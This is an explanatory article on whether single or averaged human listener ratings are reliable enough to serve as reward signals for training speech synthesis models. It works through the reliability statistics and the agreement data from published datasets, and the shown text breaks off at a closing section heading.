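# The reliability of single listener ratings as a reward for training speech synthesis

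## From listeners' ratings to a training signal

Text-to-speech (TTS) systems turn written text into spoken audio. Developers have long asked listeners to judge finished systems. More recently, they have also begun using listeners' judgements in training, so that a system learns to produce speech people rate highly. But listeners disagree with one another, and the same listener may score the same recording differently on another day. How much a system can learn from these scores depends on how reliable they are.

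Suppose a model generates four versions of one sentence, and a single listener scores the naturalness of each clip from 1 to 5, giving 4, 3, 5 and 3. The training algorithm then changes the model so that speech like the third clip becomes more likely and speech like the second and fourth less likely. If the listener missed a click in the third clip, or enjoyed that reading more than most people would, the model still changes in the same way. In one experiment in *Enhancing Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis with Human Feedback*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) also used batches of four, but three listeners heard each batch and picked two desirable and two undesirable clips.

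### Ratings and comparisons

The most common listening test uses a five-point scale. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for speech synthesis in Pashto, gives the usual labels: 1 is bad, 2 poor, 3 fair, 4 good and 5 excellent. These labels follow recommendations of the International Telecommunication Union. The average of the ratings is called the mean opinion score, or MOS. Researchers usually report one MOS for a whole system, averaged over many clips. If ten listeners each rate the same 40 clips, the system's MOS averages 400 ratings, but each clip's score averages only ten. Training needs a score for each clip, so in this example it would have to use the ten-rating averages.

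A score of 3 can mean different things in different tests. Chen and colleagues labelled it "neither natural nor unnatural", which is not quite the same as "fair". Google's researchers allowed half points, which gave their scale nine steps instead of five. In *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025), a guide for reviewers of research papers, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues call naturalness under-specified because impressions of it depend on the context and the listener. They also warn against comparing MOS values from separate tests. A system with 4.1 in one study may be no better than one with 3.9 in another.

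In a pairwise comparison, a listener hears two clips and decides which is better. Some tests allow a tie, and some ask how large the difference is, as *SpeechJudge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did with a five-step scale. The listener doesn't have to decide what counts as a 4, and Cooper and colleagues note that comparisons can bring out finer differences than MOS tests. But a plain comparison only ranks the two clips, so it doesn't show whether both are bad.

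Chen and colleagues argued in 2024 that people struggle to compare clips because TTS models produce such similar speech from the same text and voice sample. Zhang and colleagues have since collected judgements on 99,000 pairs, some from two different models and some from the same model, so gathering such data is feasible. The objection still matters for the four-clip case above, where all the clips come from one model and may differ very little.

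### From judgement to update

*Can LLM Agents Automate Reinforcement Learning for Text-to-Speech?* (2026) divides this kind of training into data, a proxy that supplies the reward, and an algorithm that updates the model. Developers need the proxy because a model may generate many thousands of clips during training, far more than people can listen to.

One such proxy is a reward model, a second model that developers train on human judgements so that it can score new clips in place of listeners. *SpeechJudge* includes one, and *M5-TTS* (2026) describes another, VoiceJudge, which its developers trained on about 100,000 pairs that people had judged. In the standard version for pairwise data, the reward model gives every clip a score. If d is the score of clip A minus the score of clip B, the predicted chance that a listener prefers A is

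1 / (1 + e^−d).

Two samples with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scored sample's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make listeners' actual choices as probable as possible. The result is only an estimate of what people would choose, and it has errors. In a test by the M5-TTS developers, VoiceJudge's preference changed in 23 of 311 pairs when the order was reversed.

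In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the generator produces clips, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring speech more likely. A penalty usually keeps the generator close to its starting point so that it does not drift into odd speech that happens to score well. One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each clip's score with the average for its group. The four scores in the opening example average 3.75, so the clips receive +0.25, −0.75, +1.25 and −0.75. Many versions of GRPO then rescale these values. Training makes clips with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

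Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It takes pairs of a preferred and a rejected clip and trains the generator on them directly. The formula above still applies, but d now comes from the generator itself:

d = β × [log(p(A) / p₀(A)) − log(p(B) / p₀(B))].

Here p is the probability that the generator being trained assigns to a clip, p₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original generator assigns to it, and β is a scaling factor. If listeners preferred A, training increases d, which raises A's probability relative to B's. Zhang and colleagues tried both routes on one TTS model. They applied DPO to the human preferences, and they also trained a reward model and used it to guide further training. A related method, KTO, learns from a good-or-bad label on each clip and needs no pairs.

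Many systems that learn from "preferences" don't use listeners. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) point out in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* that developers often rank clips by automatic measures, such as how accurately a speech recogniser transcribes them or how closely the voice matches the intended speaker. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) uses DPO with these two aims. Good results from such systems support the training method, but they are not evidence that human ratings work as a reward.

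### One listener, or one number

A "single-rating reward" can mean a single rating, where one listener judges a clip once, or a single-number reward, where several listeners judge the clip but training keeps only one score.

Sellam, Bapna and colleagues (2022) came close to using single ratings in *SQuId*. At Google, they trained a model to predict naturalness scores, using 969,589 clips from a dataset that averaged 1.4 ratings per clip. SQuId is an evaluation tool, but a predictor like it can also supply a reward. Chen and colleagues used one called MOSNet that way in a comparison system.

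In *GSRM*, Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained a speech model with a single-number reward. An average of 6.8 people rated each recording. The researchers averaged the ratings, rounded the result to a whole number and trained a reward model to reproduce it. The reward model rates several qualities of a new clip, and a fixed rule combines those ratings into one number for reinforcement learning. Listeners found the resulting speech model more natural than the original in 82% of comparisons, so an averaged score can carry useful information. The researchers did not test a version that kept the spread of ratings, so the experiment does not show whether averaging made the speech model worse.

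A single rating may be unrepresentative by chance, because it came from an unusually strict or distracted listener. More ratings of the same clip would reduce this problem, but a single-number reward would still hide disagreement between listeners. A clip averages 3 whether a hundred people all rate it 3 or fifty rate it 1 and fifty rate it 5, and a larger panel would only measure that average more precisely. Rounding the average loses a little more information, since 2.6 and 3.4 both become 3.

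Summarizing the ratings differently can help with some of these problems. *Rethinking Mean Opinion Scores in Speech Quality Assessment* (2025) assumes that a listener has a continuous opinion, say 3.4, and picks the nearest whole number. Its method estimates the distribution of those underlying opinions and uses the peak instead of the mean. MOSNet's predictions improved when it was trained on these values. However, each clip still gets only one number, which doesn't show whether listeners were divided.

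Pairwise data can also lose disagreement. Zhang and colleagues had two people judge each pair and added a third when they disagreed. For training, they used the majority verdict and discarded ties and pairs on which all three gave different answers. In *REAL*, Song, Lian and colleagues (2026) asked ten people about each pair in one of their test sets and kept only the pairs with a majority of at least seven to three. That is sensible for a test that needs a right answer, but as a training label, a seven-to-three result would look the same as a unanimous one. The formula for reward models can represent the difference, because a 70% preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.85. But the reward model cannot learn that gap from the pair once the developer replaces the ten votes with one winner.

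### Noise, offset and taste

Ratings of the same clip differ for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. The invented ratings below illustrate three of these reasons. Clip 1 is clean but rather flat, clip 2 is lively with a slight hiss, and clip 3 drops a word.

| Listener | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Listener's average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ana | 4 (3 when she hears it again) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
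| Ben | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Carla | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Clip's average | 4 | 4 | 2 | |

*The averages use first ratings only.*

Ana's change from 4 to 3 is rating noise, variation that does not recur when the same person rates the same clip again. She may have been less attentive the second time, or her opinion may be near 3.5, so that she sometimes rounds up and sometimes down. With her second rating, clips 1 and 2 have the same score, although she had preferred clip 1.

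Ben scores every clip one point higher than Ana first did, a difference called a listener offset. The offset does no harm if Ben scores all the clips, because the differences between their scores stay the same. In the four-clip example, a listener one point stricter would give 3, 2, 4 and 2, and GRPO would calculate the same four values as before. But the offset distorts comparisons when different people score different clips. If Ana rates clip 1 and Ben rates clip 2, both clips get a 4, even though Ana and Ben agree that clip 1 is better.

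Carla is no more generous than Ana on average, but she likes lively speech and doesn't mind the hiss. If she makes the same choice every time, this is a difference in taste, not an error. Real listeners face the same trade-off. Zhang and colleagues found that their reward model's remaining mistakes often involved comparisons between clean but robotic speech and slightly noisy but lively speech. Taste also includes how much a listener likes the speaker's voice, as Cooper and colleagues note. When two systems use different voices, part of the gap in their ratings may come from the voices.

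Clips 1 and 2 received the same three scores, a 3, a 4 and a 5, so both average 4 and recording the spread would not tell them apart. Yet two of the three listeners, Ana and Ben, prefer clip 1, and a majority vote would choose it. They each prefer it by one point, while Carla prefers clip 2 by two points, and the average gives the strength of her preference full weight. Whether that strength should count is a decision about what the system is for, which more data cannot settle.

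Researchers need overlapping ratings to tell the three effects apart. Repeated ratings of one clip by the same person show how noisy that person's ratings are. Ratings of the same set of clips by several people show offsets, and if those people also repeat their ratings, researchers can detect lasting differences in taste. If each clip has only one rating, each from a different person, an odd score could come from any of the three effects or from the clip itself.

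### The positions

Chen and colleagues argue that the training objective should include the variability in ratings, because listeners differ in physical state, cognitive biases and experience, and an average alone discards this information. Their method makes smaller updates on clips whose ratings are uncertain. This makes sense when the uncertainty comes from noise, but it is harder to justify when listeners' tastes differ, because a clip that half the audience loves and half dislikes may be exactly right for the half that loves it.

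Yasuda and Toda (2023), in *Analysis of mean opinion scores in subjective evaluation of synthetic speech*, doubt that a MOS from few ratings makes good training data, because it may be far from the average of a much larger sample. They were writing about models that predict speech quality, not speech generators, but the concern also applies when such a predictor supplies the reward. They recommend comparisons, which they describe as less noisy, faster for the listener and unaffected by differences in how people use the scale. Comparisons do remove a steady offset in a listener's scores; Carla would still choose clip 2.

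A limited budget of ten thousand ratings can cover ten thousand clips once or a thousand clips ten times. The case for single ratings is that a model learns from patterns across the whole collection. If the rating errors are independent, those that are too high tend to cancel those that are too low, and the model benefits from the wider coverage. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, proved that for classification, labelling many examples once is the better use of a fixed budget when the quality of the annotators exceeds a threshold. SQuId offers some practical support. It correlated with human ratings 50% better than the strongest baseline, which had far less data. Its correlations for individual clips were still low, from below 0 to a little over 0.3 depending on the language and region, though noise in the test ratings probably accounts for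 part of that.

The argument depends heavily on the errors being independent. If one strict listener rates most of the clips from one voice, the errors all lower that voice's ratings, and the model may learn that the voice is bad. A taste shared by a whole panel also biases the ratings in one direction. The annotators for *SpeechJudge* were professional raters in China, and Zhang and colleagues say that the data mainly reflect the preferences of Chinese and Chinese–English bilingual listeners. Another hundred thousand pairs from the same panel would measure those preferences more precisely but wouldn't show what other listeners prefer.

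## What statistics says about a single rating

Statisticians separate the influences on a rating by writing it as a sum. When listener j rates clip i,

rating = μ + qᵢ + bⱼ + tᵢⱼ + e.

Here μ is the average over all clips and listeners, and qᵢ is the clip's quality, meaning how far above or below μ a very large panel would place it. The other three terms are the listener offset (bⱼ), taste (tᵢⱼ) and noise (e) from the example with Ana, Ben and Carla. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019) uses the same five terms to describe repeated measurements of patients.

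Carla's 5 for clip 2 in the invented table illustrates the sum. The nine first ratings average 3.33. Clip 2's average is 0.67 above that and Carla's is 0.33 below it, so the predicted rating is 3.67. The remaining 1.33 is taste and noise together.

Recommendation P.913 of the International Telecommunication Union removes offsets with similar arithmetic. The researcher subtracts each clip's average from its ratings, averages the differences for each listener, and subtracts that average from all the listener's ratings. This lowers Ben's ratings by 0.67 and raises Ana's and Carla's by 0.33. Ana and Ben then have identical scores of 4.33, 3.33 and 2.33. The method can only find offsets relative to the rest of the panel. If every listener were a point too generous, the ratings would look the same as if every clip were a point better.

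Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, go further and estimate how inconsistent each person is. Their method gives inconsistent people less weight, which limits the effect of someone who clicks at random. An earlier model, in *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* (2016), also accounts for ratings being more scattered for some video content. Neither model has a term for taste, so a listener with steady but unusual tastes looks unreliable. In the invented table, Carla's leftover differences are twice as large as Ana's or Ben's, so the 2020 method would start by giving her a quarter of the weight it gives each of them. Clips 1 and 2, which had tied at 4, would then score 4.22 and 3.56.

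### Which ratings separate which terms

How much of the sum a researcher can recover depends on who rated what.

| Design | What the ratings can separate |
|---|---|
| One rating per clip, each from a new listener | Nothing |
| One rating per clip, each listener rating many clips chosen at random | Offset from everything else |
| Several ratings per clip, with new listeners for every clip | Quality from everything else |
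| The same listeners rate every clip once | Quality and offset, with taste and noise still mixed |
| The same listeners rate every clip at least twice | All four |

Liljequist and colleagues show that when each listener rates a clip only once, taste and noise combine into one mathematical term that no analysis can separate.

In the first experiment of *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* (Lavan and Sutherland, 2024), about 30 people judged 84 recorded voices for a trait such as trustworthiness, on a scale from 1 to 9, and then judged them all again in a new random order. For trustworthiness and friendliness, personal taste accounted for about as much of the variation as the impressions that listeners shared. These were impressions of human speakers, and the balance may be different for the naturalness of synthetic speech.

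In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people rated how dominant unfamiliar faces looked. Each person's first and second ratings had a correlation of 0.62, but ratings from different people had a correlation of only 0.37. If each rating is the sum of a shared view, personal taste and noise, the three account for about 37%, 25% and 38% of the variation within a person's ratings. For ratings of gender, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.79, so taste accounts for only about 8%.

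The time between the two ratings also matters. A listener who remembers the first answer may repeat it, which makes the noise look smaller than it is. If both ratings come from the same session, a mood that lasts through it can be mistaken for taste. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, tested their 62 listeners in two sessions and still found that preferences among voices differed widely from person to person.

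### Reliability

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it measures how much each term varies. If Q, B, T and E are the variances of quality, offset, taste and noise, and the terms are independent, the reliability of a single rating is

R = Q / (Q + B + T + E).

This is one form of the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is 1 if ratings differ only because the clips do, and 0 if the clips have no effect on them. Liljequist and colleagues call reliability below 0.5 evidently poor, because the unwanted variance then exceeds the variance of interest. They add that researchers often regard values above 0.8 or 0.9 as good or excellent, but the level needed depends on the use.

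The formula above is the "absolute agreement" version. The "consistency" version leaves out B and applies when the same listener rates all the clips being compared. A dataset can therefore have two correct reliabilities, and the right one for training depends on how the developer assigned listeners to clips.

Suppose the quality of clips from many TTS systems has a variance of 0.64, and the error variances also add up to 0.64, with 0.16 from offsets, 0.16 from taste and 0.32 from noise. Then R is 0.50. If the terms follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a clip that one listener rates two points above the mean has an expected quality only one point above the mean.

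Averaging over k listeners divides the error variance by k and leaves the quality variance alone. The reliability of the average is

Rₖ = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. In the example, the average of four ratings has a reliability of 0.80 and the average of ten has 0.91, assuming each rating comes from a different listener. The average of ten ratings from one person has a reliability of only 0.65, because averaging them reduces the noise but not that person's offset and taste.

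Published papers often give only the reliability of an average, and the formula can be turned round to recover the figure for one listener:

R = Rₖ / (k − (k − 1)Rₖ).

*ParsVoice* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Faili and Shakery, 2025) reports that the average of seven listeners' ratings of synthetic Persian speech had a reliability of 0.82 for naturalness and 0.59 for similarity to the intended speaker. A single listener's rating would have a reliability of about 0.39 for naturalness and 0.17 for similarity.

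*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) reports a reliability of 0.312 for one listener's ratings of spoken chatbot answers and 0.806 for the average of about nine listeners. The formula predicts 0.807 for that average. However, both reported figures come from the same estimated variances, so the match only confirms the arithmetic. A real test would compare the averages of two separate panels.

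The formula also assumes that listeners' errors are independent. If the whole panel overrates a clip because it came straight after a terrible one, the shared error makes their ratings agree, so the calculation counts it as quality.

### When all the clips are similar

Reliability depends on the clips as much as on the listeners. If the same listeners, with the same error variance of 0.64, rate clips from a single model whose quality variance is only 0.09, then

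R = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.64) = 0.12.

The clips now differ less in quality, though the listeners are just as careful as before. A clip that one listener rates two points above average is expected to be only a quarter of a point better than average. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes 29 ratings per clip instead of four. Training usually involves this second kind of comparison, as in GRPO. High reliability in a test of many systems is therefore weak evidence that single ratings can guide training.

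The error variance in the example is realistic. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes a test of software that adjusts the tone of audio on request. Across 660 ratings on a five-point scale, the residual variance was 0.79, and differences between the requests contributed another 0.25. In a large dataset, such differences count as real differences between clips and raise the reliability. They disappear when training compares several outputs for the same request, just as differences in sentence difficulty do when every clip contains the same sentence.

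Two voice experiments fit this pattern. Lavan and Sutherland's second experiment used speakers from a narrower range of ages than their first, and listeners' shared impressions explained less of the variation in age ratings. The recordings also differed in other ways, but the researchers attribute the change to the narrower range. For *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?*, Li, Nayak and Coler (2026) made all 192 clips with one TTS model and one voice, varying the speed, pitch and loudness. Naturalness ratings were high throughout, and the reliability of a single listener was 0.04.

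Listeners may adapt to a narrow range of quality by spreading their ratings over more of the scale, so that a small flaw lowers a rating by a whole point. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) tested this by narrowing a pool of 187 systems in steps to the best 11. Spreading the ratings would make small differences easier to record on a coarse scale. But it would also increase the effect of listeners' perceptual errors on the ratings, so reliability might hardly improve.

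### Putting two clips in the right order

Suppose clip A is better than clip B by d points, and a different listener rates each one. If each rating has a bell-shaped error with standard deviation s, the difference between the two ratings averages d and has a standard deviation of √2 × s. The chance that A gets the higher rating is

Φ(d / (√2 × s)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An error variance of 0.64 means that s = 0.8. For a difference of d = 0.3, which is typical of two clips from the single model above, the chance is about 0.60. Guessing would give 0.50.

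Averaged over all possible pairs, the chance of the right order depends only on reliability:

1/2 + arcsin(√R) / π.

This gives 0.75 for clips from many systems and 0.61 for clips from one model, so nearly four in ten preference labels for that model's clips would be wrong.

These figures are for ratings that can take any value. On a five-point scale, many pairs tie. If A and B have true averages of 3.9 and 3.6 and listeners round their opinions to the nearest whole number, about 43% of pairs are ranked correctly, 24% are ranked incorrectly and 33% tie.

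If the same listener rates both clips, the listener's offset cancels. In the running example, this removes 0.16 of the error variance and raises the chance of ordering the clips correctly from 0.60 to 0.62. If offsets made up half the error variance, the chance would rise to 0.65. Using the same listener takes no extra ratings, but the gain is modest unless listeners differ greatly in how strict they are.

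Asking that listener to rate both clips many times would also remove the noise, and the chance of ranking the clips correctly would approach 0.70. It could go no higher because 30% of listeners in this example actually prefer B. Adding new listeners has no such limit. With ten ratings of each clip from different people, the averages fall in the right order about 80% of the time, and with 24 ratings about 90%. A counts as the better clip here because the average listener prefers it, so the label would still be wrong for the 30% who prefer B.

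### Can ordered categories be averaged?

All these calculations treat the gap between 1 and 2 as equal to the gap between 4 and 5. The labels only guarantee an order. "Good" is better than "fair", but nobody has measured by how much. A clip rated "fair" twice averages 3, and so does a clip rated "poor" once and "good" once. If the step from fair to good feels larger to listeners than the step from poor to fair, the second clip is better.

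Researchers have argued about this for decades. In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) still find little consensus among specialists in human–computer interaction, and they favour cumulative link models. These models assume that each person has an opinion on a continuous scale and reports a category based on which thresholds that opinion passes. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced. Such a model can still include quality, listener offset and taste, but they add up to the hidden opinion instead of the reported number.

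Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, show that averaging ratings can produce false differences, hide real ones and reverse the order of two groups. For example, a reversal can happen near the top of the scale. Suppose opinions of clip A have a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and opinions of clip B have a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Listeners round to the nearest category, and anyone above 4.5 has to answer 5. Clip A then averages 4.57 and clip B only 4.31, because the scale caps B's highest opinions at 5 but still records its low ones. Liddell and Kruschke warn that there is no sure way to detect such errors by analysing the averages.

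The example assumes that listeners' opinions follow a bell curve. Both clips get a 5 from 58% of listeners, and B comes out ahead only if some of those who gave it a 5 have opinions of it well above 5. This follows from the assumed curve, but the ratings cannot show it directly.

Defenders of averages reply that methods based on means and variances, which statisticians call parametric, often work well even when their assumptions fail. In *MOS vs. AB*, Camp, Kenter and colleagues defend averaging in speech tests. They point out that many statisticians dispute the ban on it, and that a strict ordinal view would rule out useful tools such as ordinary confidence intervals. Whether parametric methods work well still depends on the ratings. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), a study of caption quality, the researchers expected both approaches to give similar results because their ratings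 were not very lopsided and few lay at the ends of the scale. They ran their three main analyses both ways to check.

Ratings of good synthetic speech often cluster near the top of the scale, where averages are least reliable. The defence of averaging also concerns averages over many ratings, as in a comparison of two systems. In training, GRPO may subtract individual scores from one another, which treats the gap between 4 and 5 as equal to the gap between 3 and 4. The robustness of averages does not justify this. Pairwise training avoids the problem by using only the order of the clips.

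## How far listeners agree in existing datasets

When several people rate the same clips, the agreement between their ratings shows how reliable one listener is. Papers usually report how well two averages correlate, or how many panels reached a majority, so estimating one listener's reliability from these figures takes some arithmetic and a few assumptions.

### Ratings of naturalness

Shen and colleagues gathered ratings of 6,579 dialogues, each about 50 seconds long, generated by an in-house TTS system. To measure agreement on how human the speech sounded, they split each dialogue's raters at random into two groups and averaged the scores in each group. The correlation between the two averages across dialogues was 0.533, and it was 0.532 for 490 dialogues from a different speech model.

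Each dialogue had an average of 6.8 raters, so each group had about 3.4. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a correlation of 0.533 between the groups means a reliability of about 0.25 for one rater and 0.70 for the whole panel. The calculation assumes equal panel sizes and independent rater errors. Listener offsets count as error here because the random split put strict raters sometimes in one group and sometimes in the other. Counting them as error suits a training set in which different people score different clips.

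The mean squared difference between the two groups' averages was 0.301. This and the correlation imply a variance of about 0.17 in quality between dialogues and an error variance of about 0.51 for a single rating. The corresponding standard deviations are about 0.4 and about 0.7 points.

Shen and colleagues call 0.533 strong agreement and treat it as an upper limit on how closely an automatic predictor can match human raters, but this limit is too low. A predictor that knew the true quality of every dialogue would correlate at about 0.73 with the average of one group and 0.83 with the average of the whole panel, because only the raters' errors would lower the correlation.

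The Persian ratings that Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues collected also cover a single model, which produced 90 clips in the voices of 42 speakers. As calculated above, one listener's reliability was about 0.39 for naturalness and 0.17 for similarity to the speaker. For intelligibility, the average of seven listeners had a reliability of 0.808, which converts to about 0.38 for one listener. The researchers also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between individual ratings and is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.418 for naturalness, 0.368 for intelligibility and 0.146 for similarity. These values are close to the converted figures, though both come from the same ratings.

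The panel's 11 women gave lower average scores than its 11 men on all three questions, by 0.30 points for naturalness, 0.42 for intelligibility and 0.48 for similarity. In such a small panel, a few people who consistently score much higher or lower than the rest could produce gaps of this size.

### Agreement depends on the question

Intelligibility and speaker similarity both averaged 4.03 in the Persian test, but a single listener's rating was more than twice as reliable for intelligibility. High scores alone therefore don't explain the low agreement on similarity. The intelligibility question was more concrete, since listeners saw the text and could check for missing or mispronounced words. To judge similarity, they had to weigh pitch, voice quality and other features. The model may also have imitated all 42 speakers about equally well, which would leave few differences for listeners to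 agree on.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *QualiSpeech*, asked about more qualities. Their dataset has about 14,600 English clips, and one listener annotated each of them, because a full annotation took around six minutes. For test clips from BVCC, a collection of synthetic speech from past competitions, the researchers gathered two further annotations. The average correlations between annotations of the same clip were:

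| Quality | Correlation between two annotations |
|---|---:|
| Background noise | 0.728 |
| Distortion | 0.682 |
| Listening effort | 0.653 |
| Continuity | 0.604 |
| Overall quality | 0.603 |
| Naturalness | 0.458 |
| Speaking speed | 0.316 |

If the three annotations came from different people, these correlations directly estimate the reliability of one listener's ratings. A developer could therefore rely on single ratings much more for reducing background noise than for making speech sound natural.

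These data also confirm that a predictor can correlate more strongly with averaged ratings than listeners do with one another. A model that Wang and colleagues trained on single annotations correlated at 0.420 with individual naturalness scores and at 0.522 with the average of three. The second correlation is higher than the 0.458 between listeners because averaging removed some of the error from the scores.

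Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern in the table to some qualities being more subjective than others, but the choice of clips probably contributed too. They mixed noise of varying loudness into a fifth of the synthetic speech, so the clips differed greatly in noise, which makes noise ratings more reliable.

Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) show in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* that including recordings with obvious faults can raise the measured agreement between listeners. Three raters scored 209 recordings of conversations with a customer-support voice agent on eight qualities. The recordings included 57 copies that the researchers had deliberately damaged, for example by adding noise or cutting the sound off mid-sentence. For audio clarity, the average rank correlation between two raters was 0.47 across all the recordings, the highest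 of the eight qualities, but only 0.07 across the 152 undamaged ones. For the naturalness of the agent's rhythm and intonation, the correlation was low either way, at 0.11 with the damaged copies and 0.14 without them.

Sayyad and colleagues caution that such figures can exaggerate disagreement. Most of the ratings were near the top of the scale, and when nearly every recording gets a 4 or a 5, a one-point difference is enough to change the ranking substantially. But the raters did differ in how strict they were, since one averaged 3.74 for speech clarity and another averaged 4.85. Whatever the cause of the disagreement, a training algorithm that compares recordings learns very little from ratings that barely rank them.

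Listeners may also agree because they make the same error. In *QualiSpeech*, two annotators' scores for overall quality correlated at 0.60. BVCC already had scores from an earlier test, each an average of eight ratings, and the new annotations correlated with those at 0.55. If the two tests had measured the same thing and the earlier listeners had been as reliable as the new annotators, the correlation should have been about 0.75. Noise added after the earlier test explains part of the gap. The panels may also have had different standards. The 25 *QualiSpeech* annotators were all native Mandarin speakers in their twenties, rating English speech.

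### Agreement on which clip is better

The largest set of comparisons is *SpeechJudge*, with 99,000 pairs and 69 annotators. To analyse agreement, Zhang and colleagues reduced the five-step answers to three: the first clip is better, the second is better, or they tie. All votes matched for 51.5% of the pairs, which they call full agreement. Another 17.2% had weak agreement, where two people preferred the same clip and the third called a tie, or two called a tie and the third preferred one clip. For the remaining 31.3%, annotators preferred opposite clips.

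These percentages depend on the voting procedure, in which a third person voted only if the first two disagreed. Pairs received 2.49 votes on average, so about 49% needed a third vote and the first two annotators agreed on about 51%. This is almost exactly the 51.5% share with full agreement, which therefore measures how often two people agree. If three people had judged every pair, fewer pairs would have been unanimous, because the third person would sometimes have disagreed with the first two.

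In every pair with weak agreement, the first two annotators disagreed and the third sided with one of them. Guessing can produce the same result. If all the annotators had picked one of the three answers at random, with equal chances, 33% of pairs would have had full agreement and 30% weak agreement. That total of 63% is not far below the 69% that Zhang and colleagues observed. Their rate of full agreement is better evidence that annotators heard real differences, since it was 51.5%, compared with 33% from guessing. But that gap shrinks if ties were rare. Annotators who called a tie 10% of the time and otherwise picked one of the two samples at random would fully agree on about 42% of pairs. Estimating single-listener reliability from these figures would therefore require accounting for how often annotators called ties.

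Listeners agreed less when the TTS model imitated an expressive voice sample, such as emotional, accented or whispered speech, or a video-game character. Zhang and colleagues conclude that expressive speech is harder to judge. Differences in taste could also explain the drop, because one listener may enjoy a theatrical reading that another finds overdone.

To test automatic judges, the researchers selected 1,000 pairs on which listeners fully agreed, with no ties. This selection makes the correct answers more trustworthy, but the pairs are also easier than those a reward model processes in training.

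In *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), listeners heard an English recording and two Japanese versions of it, then chose the better version, with no option to call a tie. Nearly every comparison went to three people from a group of 20 native Japanese speakers. In the test set, the three listeners agreed on 160 comparisons and split two to one on 116.

These counts give the chance that two random members of a panel agree. In a unanimous panel they always do. A split panel contains three possible pairs of listeners, and only one of those pairs agrees. The overall chance is

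(160 + 116 × 1/3) / 276 = 0.72.

Coin-flipping would give 0.50. For a similar test set in Spanish, with 136 unanimous panels and 156 split ones, the chance was 0.64.

Huo and colleagues report a higher figure for the Japanese test, 85.8%, which is the chance that a random member of a panel agrees with that panel's majority. With three listeners per panel, that chance is 100% when the panel is unanimous and two in three when it is split. The 276 panels alone give 86.0%, and the published figure also includes a few comparisons that all 20 listeners judged.

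The researchers call this measure "mildly optimistic" because the listener's own vote helps to form the majority. If all three listeners in a panel voted by coin flip, a quarter of panels would be unanimous and the rest would split two to one, so the measure would still come out at 75%. The 85.8% is therefore a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement, as is the 72% for two listeners, where chance is 50%.

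Automatic judges also appear more accurate when they are compared with the majority vote than with individual votes. In *DRAMA-Eval*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared an AI model's verdicts on acted dialogues with those of human annotators. On how naturally the characters interacted, the model's agreement score was 73% with individual annotators and 82% with the majority. Some of the increase is genuine, because a majority vote contains less error than one person's vote. The rest may come from selection, because the researchers excluded cases where no two annotators gave the same answer.

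### Comparing the datasets

To put comparisons on the same scale as ratings, suppose that quality and listeners' errors follow bell curves and that the errors are independent. The chance that two listeners prefer the same clip is then

1/2 + arcsin(R) / π,

where R is the reliability of one listener. An agreement of 72% corresponds to an R of about 0.64, and 64% corresponds to about 0.44. The last column of the table gives the chance that one listener's judgement puts two clips from the dataset in the same order as a very large panel would.

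| Study | Question | Clips | Reliability of one listener | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Shen and colleagues | How human it sounds | One TTS system | 0.25 | 67% |
| Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues | Naturalness | One TTS model | 0.39 | 72% |
| Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues | Speaker similarity | One TTS model | 0.17 | 64% |
| Wang and colleagues | Naturalness | Many systems | 0.46 | 74% |
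| Wang and colleagues | Background noise | Many systems | 0.73 | 83% |
| Huo and colleagues | Better Japanese version | Several systems | 0.64 | 79% |
| Huo and colleagues | Better Spanish version | Several systems | 0.44 | 73% |

*The first five rows assume one rating per clip, each from a different listener. In the last two, one listener hears both clips and chooses.*

In the Japanese test, a single listener would agree with a very large panel about 79% of the time, compared with 86% for a panel of three that includes the listener.

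The two comparison rows don't prove that comparing clips works better than rating them. Huo and colleagues built their pairs to vary widely. For example, some versions imitated the wrong speaker's voice, and others had a foreign accent. Listeners might have agreed just as well if they had rated those clips one at a time.

The three naturalness figures from ratings run from 0.25 to 0.46, and the highest comes from the clips with the widest range of systems. Even the dialogues from a single system differed in words and speaking styles, so a single rating is probably even less reliable when comparing several readings of one sentence, as in GRPO.

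### How many ratings each clip has

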